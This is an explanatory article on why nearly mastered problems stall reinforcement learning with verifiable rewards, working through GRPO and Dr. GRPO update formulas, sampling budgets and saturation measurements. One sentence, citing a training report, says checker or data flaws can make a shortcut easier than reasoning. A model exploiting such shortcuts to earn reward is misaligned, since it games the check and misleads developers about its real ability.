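# Why saturated training problems stall reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

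## How a model learns from automatically marked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own answers. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Developers use it mostly for mathematics, programming and other tasks where a program can check whether an answer is correct.

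The method has trouble with problems that a model has nearly mastered. A model that answers a problem correctly 99 times in 100 will still fail regularly over thousands of runs, but further training on that problem teaches it almost nothing. If the trainer samples sixteen attempts at a time, about 85 batches in 100 contain no mistakes, and the arithmetic that turns marks into updates leaves the model unchanged after those batches.

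### From a problem to an update

A training step begins with a problem and something to check answers against, such as the known result of a calculation or a set of tests for a program. The model then writes a rollout, which is a complete answer including its reasoning. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and draws each at random from a probability distribution, so two rollouts on the same problem usually differ and can end in different results. In reinforcement learning, whatever chooses the actions is called the policy. Here the policy is the model with its current weights, treated as a probability distribution over all the answers it could write.

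The trainer samples a group of several rollouts for the same problem. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives 8 and 16 as the conventional group sizes, usually written G. A checker then gives each rollout a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. In mathematics the checker typically checks only the final answer, so a rollout with faulty reasoning but the right answer gets a 1. The probability that the checker accepts a single rollout is the problem's rollout accuracy, p. During training, p can't be observed directly and must be estimated from k, the number of correct rollouts in the group. The estimate k/G is coarse, since a group of eight allows only nine possible values.

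Next the trainer computes an advantage for each rollout, a number that sets how strongly the update will reinforce or discourage it. The usual recipe, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each reward with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, μ is the group's mean reward, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how widely they spread around the mean.

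Take a group of 16 with eight correct rollouts. The mean is 8/16 = 0.5. Every reward lies exactly 0.5 away from the mean, so σ is 0.5 as well. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. The trainer then adjusts the model's weights so as to increase

(1/G) × Σ Aᵢ log π(yᵢ | q)

where π(yᵢ | q) is the probability that the policy writes rollout yᵢ in response to problem q. Pushing this sum up makes the eight correct rollouts more probable and the eight incorrect ones less so. Every token in a rollout shares the same advantage, the decisive steps and the filler alike. Working implementations also limit how far one update can go. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book built around failed training runs, describes the typical limit: the update stops pushing on a token once its probability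 has moved about 20 percent from its starting value.

Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). It still subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation or by the length of the answer.

GRPO and Dr. GRPO both subtract the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward. All the rollouts in a group face the same problem, so this removes the problem's difficulty from the comparison. But a correct rollout then earns credit only for doing better than the others. In a group of 16 correct rollouts, the mean is 1 and each reward minus the mean is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, and GRPO implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. Dropping the division, as Dr. GRPO does, doesn't help because the differences are already 0. Groups that are all correct or all wrong therefore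 produce no reward-driven update. Mixed groups do, but their average update weakens as p approaches one.

GRPO also assumes that rollouts are on-policy, meaning that they come from the version of the model it is updating. After an update, the trainer discards the old groups and samples new ones. This is slow. According to Verma, generation takes most of the time in a training step because it is the only part that proceeds token by token. Slightly stale rollouts do little harm, since the limit on each update allows for a few passes over the same batch. Large developers also apply explicit corrections. For its Nemotron 3 models, NVIDIA combined GRPO with masked importance sampling, which *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes as a way to account for differences between the policy being trained and the policy that generates the rollouts.

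The on-policy requirement is inconvenient when a problem is nearly mastered, because the model learns from the mistakes it currently makes, at the rate it currently makes them. Failures saved from a much earlier version or from another model are not a straightforward substitute.

### Where GRPO came from

GRPO is slightly older than the name RLVR. Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to save memory. The standard algorithm at the time, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network that learns to predict the expected reward and is typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO replaces that prediction with the group's average reward. The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 answers per question and scored them with a learned reward model, a network that grades answers, where an RLVR run would use a checker.

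Nathan Lambert and colleagues introduced the name RLVR later that year in *Tulu 3* (2024). They replaced the reward model with a verification function and trained with PPO. GRPO and RLVR have since become so closely linked that Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, describe GRPO as the usual update for RLVR.

The merger made the stall much more common. A learned reward model gives graded scores, and 64 of them will rarely all be the same, so groups in the original set-up would nearly always have had some spread. A checker that outputs only 1 or 0 often gives every answer in a group the same score. When Ellison and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics with ordinary GRPO and groups of eight, only 45.8 percent of the groups over the whole run were mixed. The rest took just as much compute to generate but contributed no reward signal. They include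 both all-wrong and all-correct groups, so the waste came from problems that were too hard as well as those that were too easy.

Anyone diagnosing a stalled run has to distinguish groups whose answers are all correct from groups whose answers are all wrong. The reward curve is a poor guide because it can flatten in a way that looks as if the model has learned all it can. The loss (the quantity that the optimizer minimizes) is no more reliable. When every group is unanimous, it can be exactly zero, or it can keep fluctuating because of an added penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Verma recommends logging the shares of all-correct and all-wrong groups from the first step, since all-correct groups call for harder problems and all-wrong groups call for easier ones. The advice comes from a run with a 32-billion-parameter model and hard competition problems, which Verma nearly stopped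 because 70 percent of the steps showed zero reward and zero loss. The groups in those steps were all wrong, but the model was learning steadily from mixed groups in the other steps.

Faulty checking can also cause a plateau. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) says that plateaus in training that language model could usually be traced to prompts that were too easy, prompts that were practically impossible, or flaws in the checker or the data that made a shortcut easier than reasoning. It adds that checker errors matter more when scores are near the maximum, because few genuine mistakes remain to outnumber them.

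### What counts as a saturated problem

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, call a problem saturated under a given policy when its rollout accuracy is close to one. They trained with groups of 16 rollouts, so they set the threshold at 15/16, the accuracy at which a group contains one mistake on average. They sampled 128 rollouts per problem and counted a problem as saturated if more than 120 were correct.

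*Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a looser screen, keeping problems on which all eight rollouts were correct. A problem with a rollout accuracy of 0.9 passes that screen 43 percent of the time. This difference may partly explain why the results disagree. Training with ordinary GRPO on problems that passed the eight-rollout screen raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 35.76 to 38.74, though a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained less than a point. Kim and colleagues, who used Dr. GRPO and the stricter screen, saw their average move from 40.6 to 40.7. The models and benchmarks also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, readers should check how many rollouts a paper used to classify problems as "saturated".

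Rollout accuracy is defined under a given policy because it depends on the model and changes as the model trains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, with eight rollouts per problem. Over the run, the share of problems with seven or eight correct rollouts rose from 16.0 to 64.3 percent. After the fifth pass, the success rate on the training problems rose from 68.69 to 77.06 percent, while accuracy on held-out problems stayed at around 72 percent. Chen and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, so saturation may not be the only cause of the plateau, but by the end most of the training effort was going into problems with little left to correct.

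Much of the change in how difficult problems are for a model can happen early in training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) regraded the same 1,948 training examples after each round of reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-7B, the number graded "easy" rose from 24 to 650 after one round, then to 697 and 736 after the next two. For the Instruct version, it rose from 141 to 1,070 after one round. These are not counts of saturated problems, because the paper uses its own difficulty scale, but they show how fast a difficulty label goes out of date.

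Ellison and colleagues point out that two problems with the same rollout accuracy are equally likely to produce a unanimous group now, but their accuracies can later diverge, with one settling in the range where groups are mixed and the other rising to the maximum. NVIDIA's developers account for such shifts. They drop problems that the starting model always passes, and when progress levels off, they measure the pass rates again with the best version of the model so far, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025).

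### Why an average over a dataset hides the stall

Accuracy on a whole dataset is an average of many rollout accuracies, and it gives little idea of how many problems are saturated. The model that Kim and colleagues started from, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model named DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, answered 82.6 percent of rollouts correctly on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. From that number alone one might expect a mistake or two in nearly every group. The problems actually divided like this:

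| Correct rollouts out of 128 | Problems | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2,455 | 32.7% |
| 121 to 127 | 2,147 | 28.6% |
| 120 or fewer | 2,898 | 38.6% |

So 4,602 problems were saturated and 2,898 were not. The average describes neither set. Simple arithmetic on these counts puts the mean accuracy of the unsaturated problems somewhere between 55 and 59 percent, close to the even split of the worked example above, while the saturated ones sat above 94 percent. Had every problem had an accuracy of exactly 82.6 percent, fewer than one group of 16 in twenty would have been all-correct. In the real dataset, a third of the problems produced no mistake in 128 attempts. (That does not prove that the model never fails on them, only that its failures are too rare for 128 rollouts to show reliably.)

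Someone who concludes from a high average that a dataset is used up would also be making a mistake, because they would throw away 2,898 problems that still produce mixed groups. The useful quantity is the distribution of rollout accuracy across problems, measured with the model that is about to train on them.

### Why better models make the problem larger

MATH was a hard benchmark when GRPO appeared. The 7-billion-parameter model in *DeepSeekMath* scored 51.7 percent on it after reinforcement learning, ahead of every open model of up to 70 billion parameters in the comparison. The much smaller model that Kim and colleagues used in 2026 scored 83.5 percent on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, before they trained it. The evaluation settings differ, but the gap is far too wide for those differences to explain.

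Yang and colleagues describe the result as a growing tension between what models can do and what they can still learn from their training data. As a model improves, more of the existing problems approach saturation. Developers can write harder problems, but good ones take expert effort and need reliable checks, and the supply does not grow as fast as the models improve. Kim and colleagues expect the shortage to be worst for the most capable models. They concede that their experiments cannot confirm this, since they used a small model for which unsaturated problems are still easy to find.

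## How the training update shrinks as accuracy approaches one

A nearly mastered problem gives a weak training signal because most of its groups are all-correct, and the occasional mixed group produces a smaller update than an evenly split group would. One remedy is to sample more groups, which turns up more of the rare mixed ones. Another is to change how the trainer calculates advantages, but this usually affects only groups that already contain a mistake. Simple formulas give the exact size of both effects.

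### The update from a single group

Take a group of G rollouts, k of them correct. Each rollout yᵢ has a gradient sᵢ, the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises log π(yᵢ | q) fastest. Let s₊ be the average gradient of the correct rollouts and s₋ the average gradient of the incorrect ones. Bay and Yearick prove that the GRPO update for a mixed group is exactly

(1/G) × Σ Aᵢ sᵢ = σ × (s₊ − s₋), where σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

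The proof uses only the definition of the advantage. The group's mean reward is k/G, so each correct rollout has an advantage of (G − k)/(Gσ) and each incorrect one has −k/(Gσ). The k correct rollouts therefore contribute k(G − k)/(Gσ) times s₊ to the sum, and the G − k incorrect ones contribute −k(G − k)/(Gσ) times s₋. Dividing the sum by G gives k(G − k)/(G²σ) times (s₊ − s₋). Since k(G − k)/G² is σ², the coefficient is σ.

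Subtracting the mean makes the update proportional to σ². GRPO then divides by σ, which leaves its update proportional to σ. Dr. GRPO skips the division, so its update is σ² × (s₊ − s₋). When k = G, σ is zero and neither method updates the model.

When one of 16 rollouts fails, σ is √15/16 ≈ 0.242, about half its even-split value of 0.5. The Dr. GRPO factor is 0.059, less than a quarter of its even-split value of 0.25. GRPO gives the failure an advantage of −3.87 and each success +0.26, compared with −1 and +1 for an even split. The single failure therefore counts for as much as the fifteen successes together, so the update depends heavily on which wrong answer the model happened to write.

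### Rarity and size

The number of correct rollouts varies from group to group. If the rollouts are independent, it follows a binomial distribution, and the expected GRPO factor is the average of σ over that distribution. For 16 rollouts and a rollout accuracy of 0.95, the sum runs over groups with one failure, two failures and so on:

0.371 × 0.242 + 0.146 × 0.331 + 0.036 × 0.390 + 0.006 × 0.433 + … = 0.155

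In each product, the first number is the probability of that many failures and the second is σ. The 44 percent of groups without a failure add nothing. The same calculation for other accuracies gives:

| Rollout accuracy | Share of groups that are mixed | Average GRPO factor of a mixed group | Expected GRPO factor | √(p(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.484 | 0.484 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 | 0.560 | 0.277 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
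| 0.99 | 0.149 | 0.249 | 0.037 | 0.099 |
| 0.999 | 0.016 | 0.243 | 0.004 | 0.032 |

The expected factor is the product of the two columns before it. Moving from an accuracy of 0.5 to 0.95 multiplies the share of mixed groups by 0.56 and the average factor by 0.57, so both contribute about equally to the decline. At 0.99, the multipliers are 0.15 for the share and 0.51 for the average factor, and beyond that almost all further decline comes from mixed groups becoming rarer. Under GRPO, the smallest possible update from a mixed group, which occurs when it contains a single mistake, is still half the usual size, but the share of mixed groups approaches zero as accuracy approaches one.

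The size of each update matters more under Dr. GRPO. Its expected scaling factor is exactly (1 − 1/G) × p(1 − p), where G is the number of rollouts per group and p is the accuracy. With 16 rollouts, the factor is 0.234 at an accuracy of 0.5, 0.045 at 0.95 and 0.009 at 0.99. Compared with an accuracy of 0.5, groups with both correct and incorrect rollouts are 0.56 times as common at 0.95, and the updates from those groups are 0.34 times as large, so the smaller updates reduce the factor more. The two effects are about equal at 0.98, and above that the rarity of mixed groups has the larger effect.

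Switching from Dr. GRPO to GRPO might therefore help on problems with an accuracy of 0.9, but it helps little at 0.99 or above. Relative to each method's signal on a problem solved half the time, GRPO keeps about twice as much signal as Dr. GRPO for groups of 16, and this advantage stops growing as accuracy approaches one.

### The square-root rule

People often say that GRPO's learning signal scales with √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong reward on a problem with true accuracy p. Kim and colleagues derive this weight to explain why training stalls. Their advantage formula uses the problem's true accuracy and standard deviation, but a trainer has to use the mean and standard deviation of the group it sampled. The two versions agree when the group is very large.

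The last two columns of the table show that the square-root rule is nearly right at an accuracy of 0.5 but overstates the signal by 40 percent at 0.95, by a factor of 2.7 at 0.99, and by a factor of 8 at 0.999. It overstates the signal because it doesn't account for groups that contain no mistakes. Once mistakes are so rare that a group almost never has two, the expected GRPO factor is close to √(G − 1) × (1 − p), or 3.87 times the failure rate for groups of 16. Halving the failure rate then halves the expected update, which would fall by only 29 percent under the square-root rule.

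Bay and Yearick correct the rule for finite groups by multiplying it by 1 − 1/(8Gp(1 − p)), but warn that this correction loses accuracy when p is near zero or one. For 16 rollouts at p = 0.99, it gives a multiplier of 0.21, while the true value is 0.37. The exact sum is easy to compute, so there is little reason to use the approximation on saturated problems.

Kim and colleagues also trained with Dr. GRPO, so the weight they derived didn't apply to their own runs. If their implementation omitted the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO prescribes, the relevant weight is p(1 − p). At their saturation threshold of 15/16, the signal is 48 percent of its value for an evenly balanced problem under the square-root rule and 23 percent under the Dr. GRPO weight. Their qualitative argument still holds, but the stall they set out to fix was probably worse than their formula implied.

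### The objectives behind the weights

The square-root rule is easier to interpret as a statement about what GRPO maximizes. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that a family of these methods performs gradient ascent on some increasing function of p, and that the function depends on how the method calculates advantages. The classic REINFORCE algorithm, which only adds up the gradients of correct answers, maximizes p itself, as does Dr. GRPO, up to a constant. GRPO with very large groups maximizes 2 arcsin √p, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*.

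The slope of the arcsine function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at an accuracy of 0.5 and about 10 at 0.99. This slope measures how much a given rise in p adds to GRPO's objective, so GRPO puts extra weight on problems that are nearly solved or nearly hopeless. The update still shrinks as p approaches one, because a small change to the model's parameters hardly changes p when there are so few wrong answers left to make less likely, and this outweighs the steeper slope.

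Real groups also never reach the slope of 10. With 16 rollouts, the slope is 3.7 at an accuracy of 0.99 and can't exceed 3.87, the size of the advantage GRPO gives to a lone failure. Bay and Yearick saw the effect in a simulation of 6,000 problems, each with its own one-parameter model, trained with groups of eight rollouts. GRPO spent 17.0 percent of its total gradient on problems with accuracies below 0.1 or above 0.9, and Dr. GRPO spent 14.3 percent. The square-root rule gives GRPO a share of 24.7 percent for the same starting difficulties, so most of GRPO's supposed emphasis on the extremes disappears at ordinary group sizes.

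Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. They all reach their maximum when every answer is correct, but they divide effort among problems differently during training. GRPO implementations also add a small constant to the denominator, and as that constant grows, GRPO's objective moves toward plain p.

Subtracting the mean sets the advantages of an all-correct group to zero, but this contributes little to the stall because the update it removes is almost entirely noise. REINFORCE without a baseline does update the model after an all-correct group, since every correct answer keeps a weight of 1, but the update mostly favors whichever correct answers the model happened to sample. A model's probabilities over all possible answers add up to one, so the gradients must cancel when each answer counts in proportion to its probability. At an accuracy of p, the average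 gradient of correct answers is therefore (1 − p)/p times as long as the average gradient of incorrect ones and points the opposite way. At an accuracy of 0.99, it is 99 times shorter. The correct answers already have 99 percent of the probability, so there is little room to make them all more likely at once.

### Correct answers to one problem overlap

Correct answers to the same problem tend to have similar gradients, so fifteen successes in a mixed group may not make up for having only one failure. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *BPPO*, sampled 16 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and compared the gradients pair by pair. Two correct answers to the same problem had far more similar gradients than the average pair of answers to different problems, and so did two incorrect answers. The similarity between a correct and an incorrect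 answer was low and negative. The pattern held at three sampling temperatures (settings that control how much the answers vary).

There are two reasons for some caution. Zhao and colleagues kept only the largest entries of each gradient, between 10 and 100,000 of them, for a model with about 1.5 billion weights. And if they took the gradients of the training loss, which includes the advantage, some of the contrast between correct and incorrect answers comes from the opposite signs of their advantages.

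Their training results are more direct evidence. They calculated advantages from the full group of 16 answers but updated the model on only two, the shortest correct one and the shortest incorrect one. Accuracy on GSM8K was 76.5 percent, compared with 76.6 percent for GRPO on all 16 answers. On MATH, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 46.1 percent, compared with 46.0. Leaving out fourteen answers per group caused no measurable loss of accuracy, although they filled the freed space in each batch with pairs from additional problems, which may have helped.

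These models were far from mastering their training problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 23.6 percent on GSM8K before training. I expect correct answers to overlap at least as much on saturated problems, where the model tends to repeat a familiar solution, but the experiment doesn't test that.

### What still acts on an all-correct group

Many GRPO runs add a penalty for drifting from the starting model (the reference). The penalty is based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the reference's. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report on training a language model for operations research, notes that the penalty stays active when every advantage is zero because it doesn't depend on rewards.

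*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested training on 190 MATH problems on which 512 rollouts from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were either all correct or all wrong. During training with groups of eight, the advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the updates. The experiment mixed problems the model always solved with problems it never solved, so it can't isolate the effect of the solved ones, although the advantage formula treats both kinds of group alike.

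The penalty in that experiment had a coefficient of 0.001, a common choice. In the penalty's usual form, given by Zhao and colleagues, a token that has become twice as likely as under the reference model gets a push of −0.0005. A token in a correct answer from a group with one failure gets +0.26, about 500 times as much. But the penalty always pulls toward the reference model, and on a saturated dataset most groups contribute no other update, so over a long run all-correct groups can undo what the model learned from mixed ones.

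Other parts of a training setup can also change the model without any reward signal. *ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a small entropy bonus, which favors more varied next-token choices regardless of the rewards. Optimizers with momentum keep moving the weights in the direction of earlier updates for a while. Kim and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, so in their runs an all-correct group produced no pull toward the starting model either.

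### How much easy problems teach in practice

The formulas predict that easy problems should teach less than problems of medium difficulty. Kim and colleagues support this by citing Zhan and colleagues, who they say found substantially smaller gains from easy questions. The numbers are less clear-cut. Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the Dr. GRPO setup and eight rollouts per question, and restricted each run to groups in one band of difficulty:

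| Training groups | Share of rollouts correct | Average benchmark score | Gain over the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% to just under 100% | 41.1 | 22.1 |
| Medium | above 25%, up to 75% | 42.3 | 23.3 |
| Hard | above 0%, up to 25% | 41.6 | 22.6 |
| No restriction | any | 45.3 | 26.3 |

Easy groups produced 95 percent as much gain as medium groups and did better on two of the six benchmarks. Zhan and colleagues call the medium groups' advantage marginal.

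This fits the distinction between how rare mixed groups are and how small an update each one gives. The easy band left out all-correct groups, and the runs used similar numbers of questions per update (about 21 for easy and 24 for medium), so the comparison removed most of the effect of rarity and left the effect of smaller updates. Under Dr. GRPO, a group with seven of eight correct has a factor of 0.11, against 0.25 for an even split. This difference may have mattered less than the factors suggest, because Adam-family optimizers, which are standard for language models, rescale each step by the recent size of the gradients. If every group in a batch has a small factor, the optimizer makes up for much of the shrinkage. A small factor does more harm when easy and medium problems share a batch, because the medium ones then dominate the update.

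The result therefore provides little evidence about saturated problems, where the difficulty is finding a mixed group at all. A second experiment by Zhan and colleagues is more relevant. Their method normally retires a question once all its rollouts are correct. When they put 10 percent of the retired questions back into the training batch every 25 steps, the average mathematics score fell from 48.4 to 45.3. They attribute the drop to solved questions replacing more informative ones. That is plausible, but nearly half of the drop came from AIME 2024, a benchmark with only 30 problems.

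### Where the formulas stop applying

Bay and Yearick's result is exact for the first update on a fresh batch with right-or-wrong rewards. On later passes over the same batch, clipping can take effect, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability. The limit is the same whether the advantage is −1 or −3.87, so a lone failure may then have less influence than its large advantage suggests. Kim and colleagues made two passes over each batch, so this could have happened in their runs.

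The number of failures among stale rollouts reflects the accuracy of the older version of the model that wrote them, and the gradients of likely and unlikely answers no longer cancel as they should. Zhan and colleagues reuse old correct answers and reweight them by how much their probability has changed since the model wrote them.

Graded rewards change the formula because σ then depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on how many rollouts passed. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* describes a scheme that gives a correct answer 1, a program that runs but returns the wrong number 0, and worse failures −0.1 or −0.15. A group of wrong answers can then produce an update if they failed in different ways. The scheme doesn't help all-correct groups, since every correct answer still scores 1.

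## How many failures a sampling budget yields, and how many are real

Kim and colleagues, in a paper they posted in January 2026 and revised that May, argue that poor access to informative failures limits learning on saturated problems. The model still writes wrong answers to these problems, but ordinary sampling rarely finds them.

The argument has two premises: models still fail on problems that look finished, and correcting those failures helps on other problems too. Either could be false while the other is true. If a model fails once in a thousand attempts through a random slip unrelated to its other errors, finding more of those slips would waste compute. The evidence for transfer comes from Kim and colleagues, who trained on the failures by starting new answers from the beginnings of failed ones. Counting can establish whether the failures exist, but the accuracy of the count depends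 on the checker.

### Failures per budget

A problem with rollout accuracy p yields an expected N(1 − p) failures in N independent rollouts, and the chance of seeing none is p^N. A 95 percent chance of at least one failure requires p^N = 0.05, so N = ln 0.05 / ln p. When p is close to one, ln p is close to −(1 − p), and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the required budget is about 3/(1 − p) rollouts.

Each cell below gives the expected number of failures, with the chance of seeing none in brackets.

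| Rollout accuracy | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 512 rollouts | Rollouts for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 (44%) | 3.2 (4%) | 25.6 (under 0.1%) | 59 |
| 0.97 | 0.48 (61%) | 1.9 (14%) | 15.4 (under 0.1%) | 99 |
| 0.99 | 0.16 (85%) | 0.64 (53%) | 5.1 (0.6%) | 299 |
| 0.999 | 0.016 (98%) | 0.064 (94%) | 0.51 (60%) | 2,995 |

The budget grows in proportion to 1/(1 − p), so each tenfold drop in the failure rate requires ten times as many rollouts. At 1,000 tokens per answer, it takes about 60,000 tokens to be fairly sure of getting at least one failure at an accuracy of 0.95, and about 3 million at 0.999.

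These formulas use the total number of rollouts, regardless of how the trainer groups them. At an accuracy of 0.99, 64 rollouts contain 0.64 failures on average, whether they form one group or four. Grouping only affects how the failures are distributed. A single group of 64 is mixed 47 percent of the time, while four groups of 16 include 0.59 mixed groups on average.

Bay and Yearick approach group size from the update instead. They ask how large a group must be before its expected GRPO update comes close to the update that a very large group would give. Their answer, which they call the group-size law, is

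G ≥ 1 / (8ε × p(1 − p))

where ε is the shortfall the trainer will accept. With ε = 0.05, a problem that the model solves half the time needs 10 rollouts, and one with an accuracy of 0.95 needs 53. The law comes from the finite-group correction that breaks down near p = 1, so it asks for too few rollouts on saturated problems. Bay and Yearick give the exact sizes as well:

| Rollout accuracy | Group size for 90% of the large-group update | For 95% | For 99% |
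|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 11 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 36 | 144 |
| 0.95 | 42 | 69 | 273 |

At an accuracy of 0.99, the same calculation gives roughly 340 rollouts for the 95 percent level, close to the 299 needed to be fairly sure of at least one failure. The numbers are similar because both targets require about three expected failures per group.

The law compares a group's update only with the large-group update at the same accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.95, a group of 69 gets 95 percent of the large-group update, but that update is itself less than half the size of the large-group update for an evenly split problem. The law is also specific to GRPO. Under Dr. GRPO, group size changes the expected factor only through the multiplier 1 − 1/G, so a group of 20 reaches 95 percent of its large-group value at any accuracy, even when most such groups contain no failure. For a saturated problem,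 the expected number of failures is a more useful guide because it means the same thing under both methods.

### What larger groups bring on real datasets

Larger groups help less on a real dataset, which mixes problems of many accuracies, than the formulas suggest for a single problem of moderate difficulty. A group of G attempts at a problem with accuracy p gives no signal with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick worked out the effect for Big-Math, a collection of mathematics problems, using 215,608 problems for which published data give the number of correct answers in 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, measured the share of groups that gave no signal while training Qwen3-1.7B on DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 competition-style problems.

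| Share of groups with no signal | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Math, calculated | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |
| DeepScaleR, measured in training | 62% | 48% | 37% | 31% | – |

Going from 8 to 64 rollouts takes eight times as much sampling and still leaves 17 percent of the Big-Math problems without a signal. On DeepScaleR, each doubling of the group size removed only about a fifth of the wasted groups. Koyluoglu attributes most of them to problems the model almost always or almost never solves. For a problem with an accuracy of 0.999, doubling the group from 16 to 32 rollouts lowers the chance of an all-correct group only from 98 to 97 percent.

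These shares overstate saturation because they include groups in which every attempt was wrong. Llama solved 7.2 percent of the Big-Math problems in every attempt and 4.0 percent in none. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 17.1 percent of the DeepScaleR problems in all eight attempts and 34.3 percent in none.

Bay and Yearick treat the 11.2 percent of Big-Math problems solved in all or none of 64 attempts as giving no training signal at any group size, but 64 attempts are too few to show this. A problem with a true accuracy of 0.99 has a 53 percent chance of being solved in all 64, so some of the "always solved" problems would produce failures if the trainer kept sampling. Kim and colleagues want to exploit this possibility.

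### Measuring saturation

Kim and colleagues sampled 128 rollouts on every MATH training problem, 960,000 in all. Of the 4,602 saturated problems, 2,147 produced between one and seven failures, and the other 2,455 produced none.

At their cutoff for saturation, an accuracy of 15/16, a group of 16 contains one failure on average. The chance of no failures is (15/16)^16, or 36 percent, while 38 percent of groups contain exactly one and 26 percent contain two or more. Problems at the cutoff therefore still produce mixed groups about two-thirds of the time, and the stall becomes severe only at accuracies well above the cutoff.

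In 589,056 rollouts on saturated problems, 2,147 problems had recorded failures, which is direct evidence that failures persist. Each had one to seven failures, so the total was between 2,147 and 15,029, or 4 to 26 per thousand rollouts. The number of problems with failures barely changed as the model improved. After 600 training steps on data built from these failures, Kim and colleagues sampled the whole training set again and found 2,124 problems with one to seven failures. Some of these may have been harder problems on which the model had improved, so the same problems didn't necessarily keep failing.

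A small number of rollouts gives only a rough estimate of a problem's pass rate. In the first version of their paper, Kim and colleagues drew 32 rollouts per problem and selected 1,000 problems with exactly 31 correct. For a single problem with that score, the 95 percent confidence interval for the pass rate runs from 83.8 to 99.9 percent. At the bottom of that range, a group of 16 rollouts has two or three failures on average, and at the top it almost never has any.

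A score of 128/128 is more informative but doesn't show that the model is perfect. The same 3/N rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 2.3 percent, again with 95 percent confidence. A model with a true accuracy of 0.99 on a problem scores 128/128 28 percent of the time, and one with an accuracy of 0.995 does 53 percent of the time.

Selecting problems by a noisy score introduces bias because some problems are selected by luck. Suppose a pool contains 9,000 problems with a true accuracy of 0.995 and 1,000 with a true accuracy of 0.90. Selecting those that score exactly 31/32 will yield about 1,233 of the easier problems and 122 of the harder ones. The selected set has an apparent failure rate of 3.1 percent, but its true average is about 1.4 percent, so another 32 rollouts per problem would produce 0.43 failures on average instead of the one expected from the score. Two-thirds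 of those new failures would come from the 122 harder problems, which make up only 9 percent of the set.

Much of the training signal in an experiment on "saturated" problems can therefore come from a minority that were never saturated. Screening with more rollouts per problem lets fewer of these through. A problem with an accuracy of 0.90 has at least 31 correct rollouts out of 32 about 16 percent of the time, but more than 120 out of 128 only 5 percent of the time. It also helps to select problems with one set of rollouts and estimate their accuracy with a fresh set, since the luck that got a problem selected won't affect the new estimate.

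The failure rate also depends on sampling temperature. Kim and colleagues measured rollout accuracy at a temperature of 1.0, the same as in training, but evaluated their finished models at 0.6, which makes unlikely tokens rarer. Measuring at the training temperature is the right way to predict how many failures will occur during training, but it doesn't show how often the model would fail for users.

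### Searching in stages

The full census used 3.32 billion tokens, and much of that went on problems whose status was clear after a few attempts. Kim and colleagues describe a cheaper search:

1. Sample 16 rollouts on every problem.
2. Set aside any problem with a failure among them.
3. Keep sampling the rest until a failure appears or the total reaches 128 rollouts.

This took 0.64 billion tokens, 19.3 percent of the original cost.

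The saving depends on easy problems having short answers. The search still runs all 128 rollouts on each of the 2,455 problems with no failures, which is a third of the rollouts in the full census. Since the total was 0.64 billion tokens, the answers to those problems can't have averaged more than about 820 tokens, compared with about 3,460 across the whole census. The same procedure would save less on a dataset where even the mastered problems need long answers, as many programming tasks do.

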